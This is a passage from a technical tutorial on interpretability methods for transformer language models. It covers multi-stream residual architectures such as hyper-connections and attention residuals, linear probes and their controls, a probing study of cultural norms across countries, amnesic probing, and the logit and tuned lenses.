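Everything so far assumes that a model carries one vector per token and that each sublayer adds its output to that vector. Some architectures differ from this slightly, but several large models released in 2026 differ so much that specifying a layer, token, direction and site no longer identifies a single measurement.

### Where normalisation and the MLP sit

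The state after layer $l$ is a plain sum of writes only if the model is pre-normalised. Post-normalisation rescales the sum after every sublayer, and *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the scaling factor. If a sublayer's output has half the standard deviation of the state and the two are uncorrelated, normalisation multiplies both by $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. After 24 such sublayers, the embedding has shrunk to 7% of its original length.

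With writes of the same relative size, norm growth in a pre-normalised model would also reduce the embedding's share to 7%. The learned scale matters more, because a post-normalised model applies it to each coordinate of the carried vector itself, which can change the direction of an earlier write. A direction that a researcher finds at layer 3 may therefore have moved by layer 10 even if no sublayer has changed it.

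Some models also run attention and the MLP in parallel:

$$x^{(l+1)}_t = x^{(l)}_t + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}_t + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}_t)$$

The equation is almost the same as before, except that the MLP reads the state that entered the layer. In the toy model from the first section, it would read $(1, 0, 0)$ instead of $(1, 2, 0)$. There is no site between attention and the MLP, and only MLPs in later layers can use what attention wrote. The state after the layer is still a plain sum. The Pythia models are built this way.

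### Several copies of the stream

Zhu and colleagues, at ByteDance, replaced the single stream with $n$ parallel ones, each as wide as the original. The state of a token becomes a matrix $X$ with one row per stream. If $k$ counts sublayers, the update is

$$X_{k+1} = M_k X_k + w_k\, F_k(r_k X_k),$$

where $F_k$ is an attention or MLP sublayer together with its input normalisation. The read weights $r_k$ combine the $n$ streams into one vector, which the sublayer processes as usual. The write weights $w_k$ set how much of the output each stream receives, and the $n \times n$ mixing matrix $M_k$ blends the streams as they are carried forward. At the start the model copies the embedding into every stream, and at the end it sums the streams before the final normalisation and the unembedding.

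The toy model can be rebuilt with two streams. Both start as $(1, 0, 0)$. Attention writes $(0, 2, 0)$ with weights 1 and 0.5 and without mixing, which gives $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. The MLP reads half of each stream, so its input is $(1, 1.5, 0)$. Suppose that it still outputs $(0, -1, 1)$, that it writes only to the second stream, and that the mixing matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

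Mixing turns the streams into $(1, 1.8, 0)$ and $(1, 1.2, 0)$, and the write changes the second to $(1, 0.2, 1)$. The two streams now sum to $(2, 2, 1)$. Without the final normalisation, A scores 3 and B scores 4.

A feature along the second axis now has a strength of 1.8 in the first stream and 0.2 in the second. For the same token at the same layer, a later sublayer that reads mainly from the first stream would pick up the feature, while one that reads mainly from the second would pick up almost none of it.

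In the version of hyper-connections that worked best, the model computes part of each weight from the current state, so the weights differ from token to token. Zhu and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. With one stream and learned weights, the validation loss was slightly worse than the ordinary model's (2.819 against 2.811). Two streams lowered it to 2.802 and four to 2.781, but eight lowered it only slightly further, to 2.778. The gain therefore seems to require more than one stream.

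### Keeping the mixing under control

Every later mixing matrix multiplies an early write, so the write no longer stays in the sum unchanged. This becomes a problem over many sublayers. If each matrix enlarged the streams by 10%, 84 sublayers would enlarge them by a factor of about 3,000.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured amplification of that order in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. They calculated the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the combined mixing matrix, which bounds how much the carried signal can grow. This sum peaked at about 3,000, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000.

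Manifold-constrained hyper-connections limit amplification by requiring each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. The model first computes an unrestricted matrix, exponentiates its entries to make them positive, and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, but the peak amplification fell to about 1.6. The final training loss was 0.021 lower than that of the same model with ordinary residual connections.

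Because every column of the mixing matrix sums to 1, mixing moves material between streams without changing their total. In the toy example, the total is twice the embedding, plus 1.5 times attention's output, plus the MLP's output, for any matrix of this kind. If the model sums its streams at the end, researchers can therefore still split a score into one term per sublayer, provided they record the write weights during the run. Repeated mixing also makes the streams more alike, because every row sums to 1 and each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones. The matrix $M$ above shrinks the difference between the two streams to 60% of its previous size at each step, which would leave only 0.6% after ten steps. Streams can keep different contents for long only if mixing is weak or later sublayers keep writing to them unequally.

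Very large models already use this design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, confirms that DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) both have manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Both models' weights are public, so researchers studying culture in a current open model may well have to deal with several streams.

### One stream tends to take over

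A model with four streams does not necessarily use them equally. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, June 2026) examined small four-stream language models with 12 and 24 layers. Most of them used *mHC-lite* (2026), a variant that omits the 20 rounds of rescaling.

The mixing matrices mixed the streams considerably in the earliest layers and were close to the identity afterwards, so each stream mostly kept its own contents. The read and write weights were uneven across streams. In the 12-layer model, stream $s_2$ soon supplied most of each sublayer's input and received most of its output, and its norm grew well beyond those of the other three. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a stream that receives more writes grows in norm, contributes more to the next input and then receives still more writes.

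To locate features, they trained a crosscoder, a learned dictionary shared across streams. At a given layer, it reconstructs all four streams from a single list of feature activations, using a separate output vector for each feature in each stream. They assigned each feature to the stream in which this vector was longest. By this measure, most features were in stream $s_3$ at the earliest layers they examined and in $s_2$ from layer 4 onwards. Stream $s_2$ also dominated reading, writing and length.

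A stream with longer states needs longer output vectors to reconstruct it, so unless the crosscoder's training first puts the streams on the same scale, its agreement with the finding about norms is only partly independent evidence. Each feature is also assigned to a single stream, so a feature with vectors of length 1.0 in one stream and 0.9 in another counts entirely towards the first, although a probe might read it almost equally well from both.

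Alimaskina and colleagues also fixed the mixing matrices to the identity in all but every sixth layer. (*GHC* (2026) calls a model with no mixing at all "Identity Hyper-Connections".) On text like the training data, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and barely changed in the larger one. But on C4, a different collection of web text, the larger model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15, so mixing could not always be removed without harm. Xie and colleagues had found that the mixing matrix accounted for most of the gain from unconstrained hyper-connections, 0.022 of a total loss reduction of 0.027. Both results could hold if most of the benefit comes from mixing in the first few layers, which would fit what the trained matrices look like.

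The imbalance appeared with 2, 4, 8 and 16 streams, and was strongest with 2 and milder with 16. It may arise partly because all the streams begin training as identical copies, so nothing gives them separate roles. When Alimaskina and colleagues let the model learn a slightly different scaling for each copy, the norms became more even and perplexity generally improved.

A larger model seems to depend less on a single stream. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four constrained streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this undid. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change and restoring stream 1 undid 67%. The lowest average for any combination was 58%. If one stream carried nearly everything, restoring a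 different one should have undone very little of the change. These figures are averages over layers, though, so they could hide a stream that dominates at some layers.

Neither study shows what happens in a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 or provides much evidence about culture. The model that Peng and colleagues trained had learned so few facts that only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed their knowledge check.

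### The stream index

In these models, a feature's position needs a fifth part, the stream index. The description of the Finnish feature in the previous section would have to add, for example, "mostly in stream 2". Without that, a researcher who trained a classifier on stream 0 might conclude that the model doesn't represent Finnish mythology at that token.

A stream's index is only a label, since Alimaskina and colleagues show that renumbering the streams, and rearranging the weights to match, leaves the model's computation unchanged. Stream 2 in one model therefore has no special relation to stream 2 in another, unless designers give the streams fixed roles, as *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) does by training them on different objectives. Directions, however, are comparable across the streams of one model, because a sublayer sends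 the same vector to every stream, multiplied by a different write weight. The constrained version does not allow negative weights, so a write has the same direction and sign in every stream and varies only in strength.

Peng and colleagues warn that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. How much has to change depends on the method. Each sublayer still takes in and puts out a single vector of the usual width, so methods that work on sublayer inputs or outputs carry over unchanged. A classifier can also read all the streams joined end to end, which tests whether the information is present anywhere in the state, while a classifier on one sublayer's input tests whether the information is available to that sublayer. At an intermediate layer, it is natural to apply the unembedding to the sum of the streams, because a model of the original design never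 decodes one stream by itself.

Replacing all the streams at one token is equivalent to the usual replacement experiment, and replacing only one tests that stream. Either way, the model computes new read, write and mixing weights from the changed state, so the experiment alters the connections as well as the streams' contents. Peng and colleagues avoided this in their removal experiments by recording the weights from an undisturbed run and holding them fixed.

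The effect of steering depends on how many streams receive the added vector. If a researcher adds it to all four, doubly stochastic mixing passes it on unchanged in each, and the total across streams grows by four times the vector. If the researcher adds it to only one, the total grows by the vector once, and the effect on later sublayers depends on how much they read from that stream.

### Layers that choose among earlier outputs

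Another 2026 design gives up the running sum altogether. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI propose that each sublayer compute its own weighted average of everything that came before:

$$h_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \alpha_{i \to k}\, v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, each later $v_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{i \to k}$ sum to 1. The weights come from a softmax over the dot products between a learned query for sublayer $k$ and the normalised outputs, so they also depend on the text. The Kimi Team wanted to stop the dilution of early writes described in the previous section. *Depth Memory* (2026) contrasts this method with hyper-connections, which blend earlier outputs into a fixed number of streams without keeping each output separate.

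Keeping every output takes a lot of memory in large training runs, so the practical version groups the sublayers into about eight blocks. Outputs within a block add up as usual, and each sublayer attends over the finished block sums, the embedding and the unfinished sum of its own block. Kimi (2026) announced that Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is built on Attention Residuals. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) gives July 27, 2026 as the release date of its weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same mechanism with blocks of four transformer layers.

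"The state at layer 20" could then mean either the input that one sublayer put together for itself or the whole set of vectors available to it. The toy model's three outputs are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, -1, 1)$. A sublayer that weights them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gets an input of 1.3 along the second axis, while one that weights them 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25 gets −0.15. A feature can therefore be strong in the input to layer 12, missing from the input to layer 13 and strong again in the input to layer 14, even though no sublayer cancelled or rewrote it. It is more accurate to describe a feature's position by which output or block contains it and which later sublayers draw on that source.

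The weights $\alpha$ are a direct record of these connections, which an ordinary transformer doesn't provide. The weights alone don't measure how much each output contributes, because the model normalises the outputs when it computes the weights but not when it averages them. An output vector with a large norm can make up most of the average even if its weight is small.

Replacement experiments also need to be interpreted differently in these models. In an ordinary transformer, replacing a token's state at layer 20 changes what every later layer reads at that token. In a model with attention over earlier outputs, replacing the input to one sublayer changes only that sublayer's output at first, and later sublayers can still read the originals. If the answer stays the same, the Finnish god's name may have come from an earlier block. To match the usual experiment, a researcher would have to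 replace every block sum available at that point, including the unfinished one.

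## Linear probes: what can be read from a state

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a label from a model's states. If it predicts well on new texts, the states contain information about the label. Training a probe takes little compute, so it is often the first test researchers run when looking for a feature.

### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model represents that a text is about Finland. The procedure has six steps:

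1. Collect, say, 1,000 short texts, half about Finland and half about other countries, and label them.
2. Choose a token and a site, for example the last token of each text and the state after each block.
3. Run the model on every text and save the states. If the stream has 4,096 numbers, each layer gives a table of 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
4. Fit a separate linear model at each layer, using most of the rows.
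5. Predict the labels of the remaining rows and score the predictions.
6. Plot the scores by layer.

For the fourth step many researchers use ridge regression. It predicts $\hat{y} = w^\top z + b$, where $z$ is the state with each coordinate rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The penalty on large weights is needed because a linear model with more coordinates than texts can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. The researcher sets $\lambda$ using texts that are in neither the training set nor the test set.

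A probe is scored by either accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is more useful when one outcome is rare, because a probe that always predicts the common outcome can have high accuracy but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Sublayers also read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, so if a linear probe works, a later sublayer could pick out the same information in one step. A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, might compute the label rather than read it from the state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a probe's results depend on what the probe can learn as well as on what the state contains.

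The weights $w$ may point in a different direction in the stream from the one along which the model writes the feature. Suppose a model writes a feature of strength $f$ along $(1, 0)$ and something unrelated, of strength $n$, along $(1, 1)$. The state is then $(f + n,\; n)$. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly $f$, so the best probe has the weights $(1, -1)$, which point 45 degrees away from the feature's direction $(1, 0)$.

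### Other explanations for a high score

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model represents, and each reason needs its own control.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Its score on new texts should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has leaked from the training set into the test set, or the scoring is wrong. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed models for geography, repeated the shuffle ten times and reported what share of the shuffled probe's error the real probe removed. If the error were 2,000 km with shuffled labels and 500 km with real ones, that share would be 75%.

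Shuffling doesn't reveal whether a probe has memorised words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it receives the vector for "walk", without using anything the model represents about grammar. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word one random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the words. Selectivity is their term for the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. In a study of mythology, a researcher could assign Thor to one random tradition, keep that label in every sentence, and see whether the probe learns it.

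Selectivity is a disputed way to judge probes. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A high control score may be partly due to the states themselves, which contain the word's identity.

A more direct solution is to group the data by word, so that all texts with the same word are either in the training set or in the test set. The probe is then tested on words it was never trained on, so memorising words no longer helps.

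Some shortcuts come from the structure of the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from models' step-by-step reasoning to predict which of them would produce the right answer if inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state was. The paper therefore compared its probes with controls in which the labels were shuffled among states at the same point in the reasoning. The probes beat these controls by 0.284 and 0.263 AUROC on average in the two models. In studies of culture, the equivalent shortcut is often to detect which country a state relates to.

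A surface-text baseline is a classifier trained on the text alone, often on simple word counts (a "bag of words"). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows why probes should be compared with one. A probe predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question fell before or after a model's training cutoff, but a classifier using features of the text, mainly the year it mentioned, reached as much as 95.2%. For predicting whether the model's answer would be correct, the model's states added at most about three percentage points over the text features.

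In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) reduced this problem by building pairs of examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. One pair contains the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps.

A text baseline can't completely settle what a probe's accuracy shows, because the model computes every state from the text, and a good enough text classifier could match any probe. A probe that beats word counts shows only that the state contains something about the text that word counts miss.

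The last control is an untrained network. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes for 164 concepts and got a median accuracy of 0.653 from a model with random weights, since even random layers pass on some information about the words. With trained weights, the median was at least 0.998, and about 90% of the concepts reached 0.99. This is strong evidence that training matters, but accuracy can't show which layers represent a concept best when nearly every score is close to the maximum.

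### Why the peak layer is a poor guide to location

What a layer writes to the residual stream stays there, so information that is readable at layer 10 is usually still readable at layer 20. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes for the kind of thinking a question requires reached high accuracy and kept it through the later layers. Researchers often report the layer where a probe scores highest, which readers can easily mistake for the place where the model keeps the information.

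*How Much is Left?* (2026) used probes to predict how many more tokens a model would write. The prediction error fell through the middle layers and levelled off in the upper third of the network, whereas earlier work had found layers 8 to 15 most informative. The paper concludes that where the information is most readable depends on the set-up.

When scores level off like this, chance largely determines which layer scores highest. With 500 test texts and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which may well be larger than the difference between neighbouring layers. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends running a small pilot study and using half the observed difference between two probes to calculate how much data a reliable comparison needs.

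Which probe works best can also depend on the amount of training data. In Wu and Wei's experiments with the Qwen2.5 models, a probe that read one layer at the last token approached its best score with fewer labels than one that read every token at all layers, but the larger probe scored higher when there were many labels. The best layer probably changes with the number of labels for a similar reason. A few labels may be enough at a layer where a feature makes up much of the state, while a fainter but cleaner version at another layer may need thousands. Model size also affects how many labels a probe needs. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the larger probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best possible error, but in one with 72 billion it needed only 240.

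Norm growth can also move the peak. If states double in length, a probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, and the ridge penalty falls to a quarter. In GPT2-XL, where norms grow nearly fivefold between layers 5 and 41, the same $\lambda$ would be more than 20 times weaker at layer 41 than at layer 5. Rescaling each coordinate first, as in the procedure above, avoids this.

The choice of token has a larger effect, as Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 16 models for spelling properties, such as a word's last letter, and tested the probes on words they had not been trained on. At the word itself, in a sentence that contained no question, the probes beat a baseline that used only simple facts about the word, and about 70% of that advantage was already present in the embedding. At the end of a prompt that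 asked for the last letter, accuracy rose at about 10% of the network's depth and again past the halfway point, and the later rise was larger in bigger models. How well the last letter can be read at a given layer therefore depends on the token, so no single layer can be given as its location.

The search procedure can also affect which layer researchers identify as best. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first picked the five best layers using states averaged over all tokens, then compared other tokens and classifiers only in those layers. This could have excluded the layer that works best for the last token.

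Several methods give more information than a peak:

- Acharya and colleagues chose the layer on one part of the data and scored it on another. Simply taking the highest score would have overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.
- *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports the first layer where accuracy reaches 60% and the share of layers above that level, along with the peak.
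- Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, look for the layer where a probe's score rises most steeply.
- *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) probes the difference between the states before and after a layer, which removes most of what was already in the stream. Even so, a layer may only have moved or repeated information that an earlier layer worked out.

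### What changes when a prompt names a country

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies to deal with culture. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. The documented norm in Indonesia is not to open it immediately. The prompt can name the country or leave it out, and it can also include a true or false statement of the norm.

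The models tested were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. Two other language models judged whether their free-form answers aligned with the documented norm. When the prompt named no country, the judges rated 43.7% of Llama's answers as aligned, 40.4% of Gemma's and 51.9% of Qwen's. Naming the country raised these shares to 58.2%, 63.2% and 74.5%.

Arif and colleagues then read the state after each block at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. For their main results they used layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 26 of 48 in Gemma and 36 of 64 in Qwen, which they had fixed using separate scenarios. They measured how far naming a country moved the state:

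$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{no country}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{no country}} \rVert}.$$

Measuring how far naming a country moves the state requires no trained probe. In all three models, naming the United States moved the state least, by 52%, 54% and 73% of the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. Countries with larger shifts also tended to gain more aligned answers from being named, with rank correlations of .56 in Llama, .49 in Gemma and .65 in Qwen. Without the five English-speaking countries, the correlations were .46, .40 and .59.

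The obvious interpretation is that a model given no country answers roughly as if it were in the United States. The answers support this: when no country was named, they matched the norms of English-speaking countries far more often than those of other countries. But the correlation could have other causes. Answers about countries whose norms the model already follows have less room to improve, and a less familiar country name might move the state further for reasons unrelated to customs. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show that a larger shift causes better answers.

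They also tested whether the models place countries with similar values close together. They averaged the states for each country, subtracted the average over all countries, and measured the cosine distance between the resulting vectors. For the 43 countries covered by the World Values Survey, they compared these distances with distances based on people's answers about family, religion, trust and other topics.

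| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer fixed in advance | 16 | 26 | 36 |
| Correlation with the survey | .34 | .28 | .52 |
| The same, after removing geography | .25 | .23 | .44 |
| Layer with the highest correlation | 8 | 40 | 26 |
| Correlation with the survey | .51 | .53 | .54 |

Geography explains only part of the agreement, and the choice of layer matters more. At the layers fixed in advance, Qwen seems to match the survey much better than the other two models, but at each model's best layer all three match it about equally well. Those best layers are far apart, at 25%, 83% and 41% of the way through the network. The correlation was positive at every layer that Arif and colleagues sampled, but treating the peak as a location would imply that each model keeps cultural values in a different place.

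Choosing the layer with the best result favours layers where chance raised the score, and one set of 43 countries isn't enough to tell how much of the .51 or .53 would remain with a different set. Fixing the layer in advance avoids this bias, but that layer may be unrepresentative, as it seems to be in Llama and Gemma. It is therefore best to plot every layer and, if a single number is needed, to choose the layer using different countries from those used for the final score.

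### Predicting whether a model will accept a false norm

Arif and colleagues trained a probe to predict what a model would do when the prompt named a country and stated a false norm for it. They counted an answer as resisting the false norm if it still matched the documented one. This happened in 17.6% of Llama's answers and 16.2% of Gemma's, but in 42.9% of Qwen's.

The probe was a ridge regression on the state just before the answer. All scenarios with the same norm stayed in the same data split, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising norms. The AUROC compared predictions only within each country, because otherwise a probe could have scored well by recognising countries for which the model often resists. The table shows the AUROC for different inputs.

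| Input to the probe | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts of the full prompt | .652 | .683 | .683 |
| State, country but no norm | .622 | .680 | .710 |
| State, false norm but no country | .747 | .790 | .844 |
| State, country and false norm | .791 | .841 | .917 |

The state before the answer contains much more information about the outcome than the word counts do, but only once the model has processed the norm. Most of the improvement comes from the norm alone, and the country adds .045, .051 and .073. Qwen's probe had more than twice as many resisting answers to learn from, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its states are clearer.

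A probe could also have scored well by detecting whether the model had learned the true norm, since models resist more often when they have. To check, Arif and colleagues scored the probe only on scenarios the model answered correctly from the country alone. The AUROCs barely changed, at .779, .831 and .915.

In another test, they trained a probe on true norms to predict whether the model would follow what the prompt stated, then applied it to false norms. The probe still scored .742, .787 and .879, while the same test with word counts gave results slightly below chance. The states therefore seem to contain a signal for following a stated norm, though in Llama and Gemma this signal is only partly the same for true and false norms.

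The best layers for predicting resistance were 14 in Llama, 24 in Gemma and 48 in Qwen, but the last layer did almost as well in each model. Comparing the scores with and without the country is more informative. The scores are indistinguishable in the early layers and separate at layers 10–14 in Llama, 18–22 in Gemma and 28–34 in Qwen, all between about 30% and 55% of the way through the network. At these layers, the country starts to help predict the outcome at the last token of the prompt. The country may well be readable in earlier layers, especially at its own name.

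### Readable does not mean used

The main objection to probes is that a model may never use the information a probe can read. Arif and colleagues raise this objection to their own probe, then run experiments that block the norm inside the model. Chelombitko and colleagues have the same reservation about their probe for mythological traditions, so they compare its results with the names the models produce.

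The classic test is amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied to BERT, an older model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the direction it used. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing each state $x$ with

$$x - (w^\top x)\, w.$$

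After one direction is removed, a new probe can often find the same property along another, so they repeated the removal until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then let the model continue from the changed states and measured how well it predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The results below come from BERT's final states, with every word visible in the input. All figures are percentages.

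| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words correct before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues' probe identified where phrases start far better than guessing, but removing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property worsened predictions. They suggest that BERT may already have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result shows only that it doesn't need them in the final layer.

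They also removed properties at individual layers. Removing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions of hidden words most around layer 3 and at layer 12, yet probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. A researcher who went by probe accuracy alone would have missed the importance of layer 3.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find. Later layers can sometimes reconstruct the property, and other properties that tend to occur with it may disappear too. Removing many directions also does damage regardless of what they encode. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 12%, so little of the loss can be attributed to grammar.

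Palit and colleagues tested whether a model uses what a probe reads by tracing which learned features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score for toxic language and which contributed to the model's next token. Switching off the features that contributed only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Switching off those that contributed only to the token changed it every time and left the score almost the same. Palit and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents toxicity and chooses its next token through separate mechanisms. However, they selected the first group of features partly because they did not contribute to the token, so the unchanged token is not surprising. Switching off the features that contributed to both lowered the probe's score by 66 points and changed the token in 38% of cases.

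## Vocabulary readouts: what the stream is ready to say

Vocabulary readouts use the model's own unembedding to turn the state at any layer and token of a text into a ranked list of tokens. Unlike probes, which can find only what a researcher has thought to label, they need no labels. Some newer versions turn states into whole sentences.

### The logit lens

The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a state from the middle of the network as if it were the last one:

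$$\mathrm{lens}(x^{(l)}_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(x^{(l)}_t)\right),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation.

In the toy model from the first section, the logit lens gives B a lead of 1 to 0 over A at the embedding, A a lead of 2 to 1 after attention, and B a lead of 3 to 2 at the end. These scores are running totals of the values in that section's table. Ignoring normalisation, a token's logit lens score at a given layer is the sum of the direct contributions of everything written to the stream so far.

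The lens tends to work well near the top of a network and badly near the bottom. It leaves out all the writes still to come. In a model with 32 layers, it omits four writes for the state entering layer 30 and 58 for the state entering layer 3.

The missing writes can change how the model represents something. An MLP in a late layer may read the Finnish tradition along one direction and write the name of a Finnish god along a completely different one. The unembedding only has to map the second direction to the right tokens, and nothing in training makes the first decode into meaningful tokens.

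The lens ranks the tokens even when the state has nothing to do with any of them. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction will have a cosine of about 0.07 with the closest of 100,000 tokens, so some token still comes first. A list of nonsense words at layer 5 doesn't show that the state holds no information. And when a sensible word first appears at layer 25, the information behind it may have entered the stream at an earlier layer.

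The lens is also limited to the next token at each point in the text. When Chelombitko and colleagues used it on Qwen-3.6-27B in its chat format, the state at the end of each of their 270 prompts decoded to "Here" at every layer, probably because the model was about to begin with a stock phrase such as "Here is the answer". They had to rewrite the prompts as unfinished sentences that only a name could complete.

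### A translator for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a small correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_l(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_l x + b_l)\right).$$

Training adjusts only the translator for layer $l$, which consists of the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the lens's output and the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's own prediction, training needs only ordinary text. The vector can supply the average of what later layers would have added to the stream, and the matrix can learn changes of direction that those layers make regularly.

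Suppose the MLP of the toy model always halves whatever it finds along the second axis and adds the same amount to the third. A translator for the state after attention would then be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0.$$

It turns $(1, 2, 0)$ into $(1, 1, 1)$, which gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 3. The logit lens at the same point gives A the higher score. The model would produce A if it stopped after attention, but it goes on to produce B.

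This makes the tuned lens easier to read in early layers but less useful for locating computations. B's lead comes from an MLP that hasn't run yet, but the translator has learned to approximate the MLP's effect and predicts B from its input. The translator is also a kind of probe, so it can use anything in the state that correlates with a particular next word. A tuned lens therefore finds the layer at which an outcome becomes predictable, which may be well before the layer at which the model computes it.

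### Do the middle layers work in English?

Researchers have used the logit lens to test whether multilingual models translate everything into English internally. The best-known test, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), tracked English-centred models layer by layer as they processed text in other languages. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a bias towards English in the intermediate concepts. Others have described the finding more strongly, saying that the models reason in English and translate at the last layer.

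A model that uses concepts shared by all languages could produce the same readout. Suppose that in a stream of three numbers, the first axis stands for the concept of a flower, the second for English and the third for French. Let the unembedding vector of "flower" be $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and that of "fleur" $(0.8, 0, 1)$. A state of $(2, 0, 0)$ contains the concept but no language, yet the lens gives "flower" a score of 2 and "fleur" 1.6. If a late layer adds $(0, 0, 1)$, the score for "fleur" rises to 2.6 while "flower" stays at 2. A researcher would see English in the middle layers and French at the end, even though the state never had an English component. The lens expresses every state in tokens, and a model trained mostly on English may have English tokens closest to its concepts.

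A model's training data does seem to matter. Sakajo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhong and colleagues that found that models trained on a balanced mix of several languages rely on those languages.

In their own tests, which don't use the vocabulary, they ran 997 English sentences and their translations through several models, averaged the states over each sentence, and calculated the cosine similarity at each layer. In the middle layers of two multilingual models, Gemma3 4B and Qwen3 8B, every language had a similarity of nearly 0.9 with English.

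The 0.9 similarity is weaker evidence for a shared space than it seems, because it includes Guarani and Jinghpaw, which the models hardly understand. Gemma's translations into English scored 35.4 BLEU from German, 3.9 from Guarani and 1.2 from Jinghpaw. High similarity therefore doesn't require shared meaning. The averages may be alike because all states have a large component in common, such as the outlier coordinates described earlier. Comparing sentences that are not translations of each other would show how much of the 0.9 is due to that component.

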